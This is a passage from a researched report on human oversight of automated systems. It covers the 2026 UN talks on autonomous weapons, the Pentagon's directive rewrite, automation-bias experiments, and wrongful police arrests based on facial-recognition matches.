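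**Changes during the mission.** The weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, including through machine learning in flight. Without this rule, a munition that found no launchers in the first hour might start to treat fuel lorries as targets. The commander would then have judged a different mission at take-off from the one the weapon carried out.

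A human in the chain of command should assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of the weapon's choice of targets, with due regard for ethics. The draft does not require this assessment for each target, so the commander could make it once, before take-off.

The draft recommends that states take measures to prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible", but it names no specific measure. Elsewhere, it recommends realistic simulations, understandable interfaces and training in what the weapon can and cannot do, all of which could help an officer watching the video feed. But the simulations are for learning the weapon's capabilities and limits, and no clause requires a state to find out whether the officer would notice that the vehicle on the screen is a crane lorry. A force could therefore claim to have met the recommendation on automation bias with an hour of classroom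 instruction.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposes stricter rules in its June 2026 paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. It would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and all those that target people directly. Other autonomous weapons would remain lawful within limits on targets, area, duration, scale and situations of use. The proposal would allow a munition that attacks launchers if its limits were tight enough, but not the same munition programmed to find people with rifles. The committee's main reason is that users of autonomous weapons are unlikely to know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

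### What states removed in September 2026

The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, issued a new version of the text in June 2026 and a revised draft report on 3 September. The group adopted its final report early on 5 September. The UN's disarmament office lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). Delegations described the cuts at a preparatory meeting the following week. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic, unofficial transcript of that meeting.

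The June version was stronger than the December draft because, as Ireland recalled, it recognised the need for autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable and traceable. Brazil told the meeting that all previous versions had included these points, but none of the three words appears in the December draft. The final report omits them too and, according to Human Rights Watch, also drops a reference to explainability, meaning the ability to explain why a system acted as it did.

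The table follows the December provisions into the adopted report, as the chair, delegations and observers described it.

| December 2025 draft | September 2026 report |
|---|---|
| Nobody may use weapons whose effects they cannot anticipate and limit | Brazil and the ICRC regretted that this ban was missing |
| States must not make, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |
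| The rules apply to design, development and use | Human Rights Watch found no reference to design and development |
| Due regard for ethical considerations | Missing, according to Human Rights Watch and Ireland |
| Human judgement and control serve compliance with all international law | The chair spoke of "international law applicable in armed conflict"; Human Rights Watch reads this as humanitarian law only |
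| A weapon cannot significantly change its mission without human intervention | Norway and France said that requirements on this were missing |
| States review a weapon again after significant modifications | Missing, according to Ireland and France |
| Measures against bias and automation bias | Norway said that bias mitigation remained, without mentioning automation bias |
| Nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine | Kept, as the ICRC noted with approval |

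Accounts of the limits on time, area and number of attacks are less exact. Norway said that the report lists only some of the measures relevant to human control. Panama said that it lacks guidance on how to apply judgment and control in practice, and the ICRC said that it mostly recalls general principles. The December wording may not have survived, so the official report is the source to quote for any particular limit.

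Most accounts blame the United States and Russia for the cuts. Human Rights Watch names both among "certain states" that insisted on changing widely supported provisions. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a *Washington Post* investigation based on documents and three people who knew about the closed talks. The three said diplomats from the two countries spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day and removed the words "predictable" and "reliable" and the provision on ethics. Neither government answered the newspaper's questions. Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) reports that, before the adoption, diplomats had also told Reuters that Washington and Moscow were proposing late deletions.

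The same investigation reported that a provision requiring people to review AI-identified military targets before an attack had been dropped. It would have been the most important clause for human review, and it might have prohibited the munition's unapproved dive. The December draft has no such clause. The closest it comes is requiring a human legal assessment, which need not be made for each target, so the stronger provision may have been added in 2026.

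The chair himself removed the paragraph banning manufacture and transfer, and left the matter to future negotiations. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the session on 3 September, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. But replacing it with "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

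The central phrase changed too. Delegations describing the adopted report referred to "control and human judgment". Days earlier, Human Rights Watch had urged them to put "human" before both nouns, in its *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Under the current wording, a government could argue that software may supply some of the control. Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, that it does not understand the phrase as a new legal standard or as a demand for constant direct control.

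States did agree for the first time on a working description of these weapons. The chair recorded that whether a system fits it depends on what the system can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition with an autonomous mode is therefore included even if its makers expected operators to approve most strikes. He also distinguished a class of targets from a "specific group of targets" that the attackers have picked out, such as a particular formation. The description covers a munition sent to find any rocket launcher in the area, but it may not cover one sent after a battery that the commander's staff identified that morning, although that munition might also dive beside a farmhouse. This gives a force that wants to avoid the rules a reason to describe its targets as a specific group.

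### The November 2026 Review Conference

The September report was not binding, and the Review Conference had to decide what to do with it. A clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was weakened during the final night. By about two in the morning on 21 November, the draft no longer committed states to a treaty, but only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the words "prohibitions and restrictions" were gone.

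A News reports that the expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said the path to a binding instrument was still open. Løvold, who favours a treaty, is more pessimistic because the consensus rule lets the United States or Russia veto any move towards binding rules. Any of the 128 member states can do the same.

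Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to the Cyprus Mail. At the September meeting, several explained why. Austria feared that states would otherwise develop many different national interpretations and undermine the law. New Zealand argued that a binding instrument would set common obligations and make compliance with existing law more likely. Mexico and Ireland thought that states had talked long enough and that the technology was advancing faster than the talks.

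France and Germany lean towards this group but would accept less. The French delegate said in September that the next mandate could be for negotiations, and that France would work on any version that could win consensus. The German foreign ministry told heise, as reposted by HeadTopics, that Germany was ready to negotiate a binding protocol that could win consensus. It did not rule out supporting a different mandate, and it considered the deadline at the end of 2028 important.

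Le Poidevin reports that the United States prefers something closer to guidelines because it believes humanitarian law already provides a framework for these weapons. Its delegate told the September meeting that experts needed more time to work out how the existing rules apply and when a modified weapon needs a new review, and proposed that states voluntarily share their practice. The United States asked for a five-year mandate, according to HeadTopics.

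Russia told the same meeting that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It accepts that humans must control autonomous weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control, and it expects they will reduce war's harm to civilians. The Cyprus Mail reports that Israel also opposed binding rules. In its September statement, Israel gave little reasoning beyond saying that the CCW is the right forum and that the expert report did not prejudge the nature of any agreement.

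The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on an immediate mandate to negotiate a treaty, and pointed to a resolution that 163 states had supported in a UN General Assembly committee the month before. It argued for acting early, as states did when they banned blinding laser weapons before their use became widespread. It also rejected the claim that new weapons will be more humane, because civilians have not fared better in today's most technologically advanced wars. We can't tell from this how much autonomous weapons contributed to the harm, since the observation is about whole wars, but Russia also gave the meeting no evidence for its prediction.

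The United States and Russia are right that distinction, proportionality and precautions already bind the commander with the loitering munition. But their argument does not settle whether someone must be able to stop the weapon when the family arrives, which is where the three standards differ. One commander may read "feasible precautions" loosely and conclude that a self-destruct timer is enough, while another may refuse to launch without a working link.

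A treaty could settle that disagreement, but only for the states that join it. Singapore warned in September that binding rules would hardly be effective without the countries with significant capabilities in these weapons. This is the best argument for staying within the CCW despite the veto. Løvold, however, concludes that states serious about the problem will now have to pursue a treaty elsewhere.

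### The rewrite of Directive 3000.09

Until states agree on binding rules, national policy will fill in much of the detail. President Trump signed a national security memorandum on 5 June 2026 that tasks the Pentagon with rewriting the American policy, Directive 3000.09, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, reports that the memorandum gave the department 90 days and aimed to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source AI for military use. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article, notes that the memorandum also instructed the department to preserve the chain of command and operational authority.

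The 90 days ended in early September, but IANS reported that the Pentagon had not released a new version by late September. The public record up to then shows what the president wanted to achieve but not what the department changed. Anyone drafting a requirement around "appropriate levels of human judgment" should check whether a new directive has appeared and whether it keeps the phrase.

Gallego objects to any revision that shortens testing, reduces safeguards or limits commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends keeping the directive's basic structure and tightening its definitions. People use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably, it argues, and may deploy a weapon wrongly as a result.

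The directive also matters more now that suppliers have less room to impose their own limits. The memorandum orders the government to terminate contracts with AI companies that want to restrict how it uses their products, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Arms Control Today reports that earlier in 2026 the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. If a supplier cannot insist that a person confirm each target, the requirement has to come from the law or the department.

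For the commander with the loitering munition, the rules on testing may matter as much as the phrase about judgment. She decides before take-off, relying on test results to know how often the software confuses a crane lorry with a launcher. If the new directive lets the weapon reach her after fewer tests, she could have the same formal authority to judge but know less about the weapon.

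## Why a reviewer who is present may not correct the system

Rules that require human review are based on the assumption that a person who looks at a wrong output has a good chance of noticing the mistake. Psychologists have tested this since the 1990s, at first on students and pilots and later on passport officers and army cadets. They found that people catch some of a system's errors, but often judge fewer of those cases correctly than they would have without seeing its output. This is partly because of how people pay attention and form judgments, and partly because of how an organisation arranges the work, which even a careful reviewer may be unable to overcome.

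### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong output without checking it or despite contrary evidence, as when an officer stops the wrong man after a false alert. She makes an error of omission when she misses something because the system did not flag it, as when an officer overlooks a wanted man in front of her because no alert appeared.

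Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who flew a simulated aircraft with a computer aid to people who flew without one. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred. They also watched gauges and a map, and had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. Half had an aid that told them which button to press and when. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right. The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events and a wrong instruction for another six.

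Students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no prompt, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges or map in front of them showed it was wrong.

Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for students without it, because the aid helped with the many events it got right. An agency could therefore have good reason to buy such a system even if it can't count on operators to catch the failures.

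Pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the display gave a false warning of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut the engine down, but in a questionnaire afterwards they said the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. A police force that asks its examiners how they would treat a doubtful match may likewise get good answers but learn little about what the examiners do in practice.

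In a second experiment, with 144 students, Skitka tested several remedies. Flying in pairs instead of alone made no measurable difference to how often students followed the aid's wrong instructions or missed events when it gave no prompt. Neither did showing the word "verify" beside each instruction, or telling students during training that they must check every instruction. Students who were trained about automation bias itself followed an average of 2.6 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no prompt.

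The result suggests that a force gains little by seating a colleague beside the reviewer. It does not show that two independent checks are useless, because the second student in each pair relied on the same aid and also had arithmetic problems to solve. People tend to make less effort when they share a task, and they may treat the computer as another person sharing it. In the first experiment, students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

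### Seeing the system's answer first

A reviewer who knows the system's answer may judge the evidence differently. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 volunteers whether each of twelve difficult pairs of face photographs showed the same person, and analysed the answers of 343. One group saw only the faces. The others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was an earlier decision by a computer or by a human. The labels carried no information, because each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest.

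| What the volunteers saw | Different people wrongly accepted as the same | Same person correctly recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels might have distracted people from the faces, or they might have changed how much resemblance people wanted before they said "same". Signal detection theory can separate these explanations. It treats the viewer much like the facial recognition software: each pair gives her an impression of similarity, and she says "same" when that impression passes an internal threshold. Let H be the share of same-person pairs she recognises and F the share of different-person pairs she wrongly accepts. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then:

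- Sensitivity, d′ = z(H) − z(F), measures how well she tells the two kinds of pair apart.
- The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures where her threshold lies. A lower value means that she says "same" more readily.

Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same person" label and 1.38 with the other, a difference within the margin of error. The criterion differed clearly, at 0.05 and 0.27 respectively. The volunteers could still tell faces apart about as well as before, but the label had moved their threshold. Telling reviewers to look harder may therefore achieve little, since inattention does not seem to have been the problem.

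Labels had the same effect whether they supposedly came from a human or a computer. Under the EU's two-person rule, a second examiner who sees the first one's answer can therefore be influenced by it in the same way, even if the police force hides the software's score.

Howard and colleagues repeated a result from Fysh and Bindemann (2018), *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, whose participants followed on-screen labels even when told to ignore them. Later work suggests that the effect grows when the task gets harder. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (Barragan, Howard and colleagues, 2022) found that the algorithm's decisions influenced people more when masks covered part of the face. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* found that people relied more on automation when they were short of time. Howard's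 volunteers had no training and no time limit, so their six extra false acceptances in every hundred different-person pairs may not be typical of police work. A rushed officer with a blurred picture might be swayed more, while a forensic examiner with weeks to spare might be swayed less.

### Faces that fool both the software and the reviewer

A hard comparison stays hard when the system's answer is hidden. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested staff of the Australian Passport Office on the kind of list they check every day. The software took a passport photograph, searched a database of more than a million others and returned the eight most similar faces. In half of the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photograph of the person in the passport photograph. Participants had 18 seconds to find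 that person or say that there was no match.

The 24 review staff, who used this software in their daily work, were right 48.1% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the 48 untrained participants. Someone who answered "absent" to every list would have scored 50% but never found a fraud. Years in the job made no difference, and individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) had already reported that passport officers accepted 14% of "fraudulent" photographs when the person was standing in front of them.

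Deference cannot explain the 2015 result, because the participants saw no scores or verdicts and the faces appeared in random order. Some photographs were taken about ten years apart, which made the matches harder to find. But participants also made many mistakes when the right person was not among the faces. White and colleagues think this is because software that searches a million faces finds strangers who look more alike than any a person could find by hand. A larger custody database is more likely to include the shop thief, but it also gives the examiner more convincing strangers to reject.

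Seven specialist facial examiners did much better, at 69.1%. They chose the wrong face less often than the other groups but overlooked the right one just as often. The experiment cannot show whether training or natural ability made the difference, because there were only seven examiners and they had been appointed without a formal selection process.

More time may not be enough either. In the paper's first experiment, students had an hour for 300 lists, with no time limit on any single list. They averaged about ten seconds per list and were right on only 45% of the lists with adult faces.

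The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* concludes that a person who confirms the software's results may be unable to correct them, because the software is often more accurate than people and its errors occur on difficult cases. Howard and colleagues suggest that people and software may rely on similar facial features and so make mistakes on the same pairs of faces.

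The problem also arises in military targeting. Suppose the camera on a loitering munition films a crane lorry through haze, and the software classifies the lorry as a rocket launcher. An officer who watches the same hazy picture may well agree. An analyst who checks an entry on a target list by rereading the phone records that produced it is in the same position, because both reviewers are relying on the evidence that misled the software.

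### When errors are rare

In the passport experiment, half of the lists contained the person, but in practice perhaps one passport application in 400 is fraudulent, according to an estimate cited by White and colleagues. They expect staff to perform worse when fraud is this rare, because people checking photo-ID in a laboratory study missed more mismatches when only 10% of the cases were mismatches. Tiredness adds to the problem, as studies cited by Fysh and Bindemann found that people become considerably worse at noticing mismatches over a single long session.

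A very accurate system can also make reviewers less watchful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Spatola reports that, in his own research, people relied increasingly on systems that gave them direct answers, and this habit later kept them from noticing even obvious errors.

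An upgrade can weaken the human check. In an invented example, a police force's software produces 100 wrong matches in every 1,000, and reviewers catch 80 of them. A new version produces only 10, but the reviewers have grown used to approving matches and catch only 4. The public is better off, since 6 wrong matches now get through instead of 20. But the reviewers' catch rate has fallen from 80% to 40%, so the force would be wrong to keep calling them a strong safeguard.

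A human on the loop has an even harder task, because the system does not prompt them to make a decision. When the family takes shelter beside the launcher, the officer watching the munition's video feed has to notice them without a prompt. Skitka's students also had to notice a gauge unprompted, and those who had grown used to prompts often failed.

### People also reject good advice

People do not always defer to a system. They sometimes reject its output when it is more reliable than their own judgment, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) notes that the type of task and the level of automation affect whether deference or aversion is likely to dominate.

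The largest of these experiments, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from a picture whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. Most then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

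They changed it in 23% of these cases. People with a middling background in AI, measured by their knowledge, familiarity and experience, were the most willing to follow the AI. Their estimated chance of switching was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that people with a little knowledge overestimate how well they understand AI. If so, a short introductory course could make soldiers more inclined to follow it. But the figures count every switch, whether the advice was right or wrong, so they do not measure automation bias directly.

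In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, participants could check the aircraft's features themselves. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of all trials in these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0%. Both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of these trials. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8% of the time and the public 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age and skill at the task.

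These rates are far below the 65% in Skitka's experiment, but the reviewer's task was also easier. Participants committed to an answer before they saw any advice, and they had nothing else to do. Skitka's students also had to manage a joystick, and their aid's instructions were right 94% of the time. A reviewer who clears a queue of mostly correct alerts works in conditions more like those of Skitka's students. The newer result therefore does not overturn the older one, though it is encouraging about reviewers who form their own view first.

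West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower rate, but Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove it. The two surveys took place three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task. In the practice rounds, they correctly identified 77% of the aircraft, compared with 52% for the public. The public's score was barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have little reason to defend their answers.

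The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was described as still being tested (4.6%). Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Testing is a sensible basis for deciding how much to trust a system in general, but it does not help a reviewer find which outputs are wrong. It could not have helped the cadets do so, because the researchers assigned right and wrong advice at random under both descriptions.

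Rejecting correct outputs can be as deadly as accepting wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the US warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it. The high rejection rate in their own experiment is less alarming than it looks, because it counts everyone who kept their first answer despite correct advice, including people who were just confident in that answer.

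### Case load, missing information and blame

A reviewer with no psychological bias might still approve nearly everything. In an invented example, a border officer has to clear 240 alerts in an eight-hour shift, which gives her two minutes for each. A proper check of a traveller's documents and history takes ten minutes, so she can investigate at most 48. If her manager counts cleared alerts, she can do the job as the agency has defined it only by approving most of them unread. Spatola argues that time pressure, productivity targets and approval from superiors can make reliance on the system a rational choice. Overload also makes automation bias worse, and *Computer Says No* (2021) cites evidence that reducing the mental load on operators reduces this bias.

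The officer may also have nothing to check the alert against. Agencies often propose to solve this by having the software explain its output. According to Spatola, a Stanford analysis found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and when users have an incentive to scrutinise the output. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

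How much an explanation helps a reviewer depends largely on whether the reviewer can test what it claims. When an explanation cites a shared surname and date of birth, an officer can compare passport numbers. If it cites a close match around the eyes, he can only look at the eyes again, and he might become more confident without having learned anything.

**Authority to refuse.** An officer may have the right to reject an output but find rejecting it much more trouble than approving it. For example, an agency might let her search a flagged traveller on her own initiative but require a written justification and a supervisor's signature to let him through. Some organisations might go further and instruct staff to follow the system. Kahn and colleagues point out that if military procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers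 who wrote the procedures. Training operators to resist automation bias would not fix the problem.

Fear of blame can also discourage a reviewer from overruling the system. If the border officer lets the flagged traveller through and he later commits an attack, the record will show that she overruled the system's warning. If she searches an innocent man, he will probably complain about the border agency, if he complains at all, and she can answer that she followed the alert. An officer who thinks mainly of her own career will therefore approve even alerts she doubts.

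An officer whose approval leads to a public disaster can also become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a system she barely controlled. Green similarly says that oversight policies let agencies and vendors shift responsibility onto junior staff. A reviewer can therefore be blamed both for overriding and for approving. But her manager sees every override the day it happens, while most wrong approvals never come to light, so from week to week she feels pressure to approve.

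Holding reviewers responsible may not make them more careful. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* and *Computer Says No* both cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias. But when Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested this on pilots of highly automated aircraft, accountability imposed by the experimenters made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors. However, the researchers found this link only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. Putting a police inspector's name at the bottom of a form is closer to the accountability that the experimenters imposed than to the kind those pilots felt.

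### When review adds accuracy

Review filters out errors best when the reviewer's errors are independent of the system's, meaning that she is no more likely to accept a wrong match the system accepted than one it rejected. Her errors are not independent if she defers to the system, accepting a match partly because the system did. They are also not independent if the resemblance that caused the software's error misleads her too.

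The table uses invented numbers to show how much this matters, although the independent reviewer's numbers resemble those of Howard's volunteers who saw no label. The software proposes 1,000 matches, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Police act only on the matches the reviewer approves.

| Invented case | Right matches approved | Wrong matches approved | Wrong share of the matches police act on |
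|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Reviewer with independent errors | 630 | 20 | 3% |
| Reviewer whom the same faces mislead | 630 | 80 | 11% |

Both reviewers reject 30% of the right matches. The second rejects only 20% of the wrong ones, so she leaves police with a slightly larger share of wrong matches than if there were no reviewer.

Even the independent reviewer rejects 270 correct matches in order to stop 80 wrong ones. If a missed thief counts as an error, total errors rise from 100 to 290. This trade-off may make sense before an arrest but may not in a search for a missing child.

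According to *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, a person and an algorithm can do better together than either alone only if the person corrects the algorithm's errors and defers to it when her own judgment is wrong. The few studies in which people see the algorithm's answer while judging pairs of faces suggest that people fall well short of this, partly because they often cannot tell whether they or the algorithm is mistaken.

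Another arrangement spares them that task by having the examiner judge the faces without seeing the algorithm's result. A third party then combines the two answers. Howard and colleagues note that such workflows have been shown to improve accuracy, citing the 2018 work of Phillips and colleagues on forensic examiners and face recognition algorithms. This arrangement suits a forensic laboratory better than a camera van, where an officer has seconds to decide.

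Independence can also come from a different kind of evidence, such as phone records. A detective who is poor at comparing faces could still correct the software after learning that the man's phone was in another city on the day of the theft.

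## What human review has achieved in policing

Police forces seldom record which facial recognition matches their officers rejected, so there is little direct data on how well human review works. Journalists, inspectors and academics have gathered partial evidence from arrest files, surveys and days spent with officers in camera vans. They found that in retrospective searches, officers often skipped the enquiries that would have exposed a wrong match. In live deployments, officers rejected some false alerts but acted on many others.

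### Arrests on a match alone

Many American police departments tell officers to treat a facial recognition match as a lead and to find other evidence before arresting anyone. The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) examined whether officers do so. It identified 75 departments that use the technology. Forty shared records of cases that had led to arrests, and 23 of those departments gave enough detail to show whether officers had looked for corroboration. Fifteen of the 23, in 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against their own policies.

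A department counted even if it had made only one arrest based on a match alone, so this does not mean that two-thirds of arrests are made that way. The 23 departments may also be unusual, since few departments keep such records.

Some officers treated the software's suggestion as fact. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match". In Florence, Kentucky, police made arrests in four cases without independent corroboration. One person pleaded guilty to theft, which suggests that an uncorroborated match can be right. The other three cases were still pending when the Post published its findings. The local prosecutor said he trusted officers to use common sense.

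British police run more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. In 2026 the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, examined how police use the results, and its *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* reports that some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a possible match. The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the national police database. About a third of officers wrongly believed that a match meets the legal requirement for evidence of identification, or were unsure. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so the true share could be higher or lower.

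Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the software and took inappropriate action, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Forces are poorly equipped to find more such cases. They are supposed to audit 1% of their search records, but the figures LBC quotes imply that only 12 of 43 forces could show they had done so. Some forces had no auditor, and two had auditors who could not open the database.

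### Christopher Gatlin's arrest, check by check

In December 2020, two men beat a security guard, Michael Feldman, on a train platform outside St. Louis, Missouri, and left him with a brain injury. The Post followed the case from the search to the courtroom. Matthew Shute, a transit detective, had a still from a blurry video in which a hood and a surgical mask hid part of one attacker's face. The software's manual required a high-quality image, but Shute ran the search anyway. The software compared the still with more than 250,000 mugshots and returned several names.

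He settled on Christopher Gatlin, a 29-year-old father of four with no apparent ties to the crime scene and no history of violent offences. The city's policy warned that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for any decision.

Feldman was the next person who could have stopped the process. He had told police that he remembered almost nothing. In August 2021, officers showed him six photographs, and he put Gatlin's in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A third officer was there to run the lineup impartially, but one of the detectives, Matthew Welle, encouraged Feldman to picture the men in a stocking cap, and Feldman then chose Gatlin.

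That identification was the only evidence when police filed their complaint. They wrote that Gatlin "has been identified" in an assault caught on video, without mentioning that the identification had begun with software. Gatlin could not pay a $75,000 bond. He spent 16 months in jail, partly because he cut off an ankle monitor while on conditional release. The prosecutor's office had a police report that mentioned a recording of the lineup, but the office says its lawyer learned of the recording only months later, when an officer brought it up under questioning.

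Gatlin's public defender, Brooke Lima, finally stopped the case. She thought the case made no sense because he owned a truck and rarely took the train. She studied the technology and challenged the lineup in court. In February 2024, a judge watched the recording and immediately excluded the identification. When Lima asked Shute whether he considered his steps a reliable way to identify a suspect, he answered, "I do not." Prosecutors dropped the charges the following month, more than two and a half years after the arrest.

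The detectives and the witness had judged the same resemblance, and the people who handled the complaint relied on their judgment. Lima and the judge had other information, and the judge had the power to act on it. An alibi check might not have cleared Gatlin, because he could not prove where he had been eight months earlier. But police had no other evidence that he was on the platform, so a rule requiring independent evidence would have prevented the arrest.

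Specialist examiners can fail in the same way. Jennifer Coulson, a trained image examiner for the state of Michigan, picked Robert Williams out of hundreds of photographs the software had returned. She later testified that she "loved" the growth pattern of his facial hair and the thickness of his lips, but he was the wrong man. Detroit police arrested him partly because of her finding, and the city has since agreed to require independent evidence before officers seek a warrant. Police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, arrested Nijeer Parks even though they had independent evidence, DNA and fingerprints from the scene, that pointed to someone else.

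Even a perfect examiner would not have helped Jason Vernau, who spent three days in jail after Miami police accused him of cashing a fraudulent $36,000 check. The software correctly identified him in the bank's footage, but the bank had sent police a clip of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a genuine $1,500 check at the same branch on the same day. The transaction's time stamp would have revealed the mistake, but his lawyer says the police never checked it.

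### Counting the wrongful arrests

The Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) counts fourteen, a figure that also appears in ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The ACLU's count is later, since it includes Gatlin, whose arrest no news outlet had reported before the Post did. The ACLU also uses a different definition, counting arrests that relied on erroneous facial recognition results. Read strictly, that definition would exclude Vernau. "At least fourteen" is the better current figure.

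The true number is probably higher, because many defendants never learn that police used the software. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) drew on records of more than 1,000 criminal investigations from departments in 15 states. When the Post published its later investigation, only seven states had laws explicitly requiring disclosure. An innocent person who pleaded guilty without knowing about the search would not appear on any of these lists.

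Nobody can calculate an error rate from the fourteen cases either, because nobody knows how many arrests followed a match. The cases do raise a question about race, since seven of the eight people in the Post's count are Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as it did white men.

Britain has had wrongful arrests too. Big Brother Watch cites Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and a roofer from Harlesden, London, whose case went to court.

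### The London trials

An officer reviewing a live alert has only seconds to decide because the person on the screen is walking away. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes how officers handled this. The two academics observed control rooms and street teams during six deployments between June 2018 and February 2019.

The software raised 46 alerts. Fussey and Murray left out three that came before the street teams were in place and one repeat alert on a person whom officers had already stopped. Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 42 as not credible and tried to stop someone in the other 26. Four of those people disappeared, usually into a crowd. Officers checked the identity of the other 22 and found that the software had matched 14 incorrectly and eight correctly.

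Eight of 42 alerts is 19%, so the trade magazine Police Professional described the system as 81% inaccurate. Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reports that the force attacked the findings. The 81% is not an error rate, because nobody checked the identity of the 16 people whose alerts officers rejected or the four who got away. Fussey and Murray warn that eight is only the number of matches that officers could verify as correct. Of the 22 people whom officers stopped, 14 (64%) were not the person on the watchlist, which is a firmer result.

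The figures can also be used to estimate roughly how well the officers reviewed alerts. If all 16 rejected alerts were false, which is the assumption most favourable to the officers, they caught 16 of 30 false alerts (53%) and raised the share of correct alerts from 21% to 36%. This calculation leaves out the four people who got away. At least two of the rejections were easy, because the software had matched a person to someone of a different gender.

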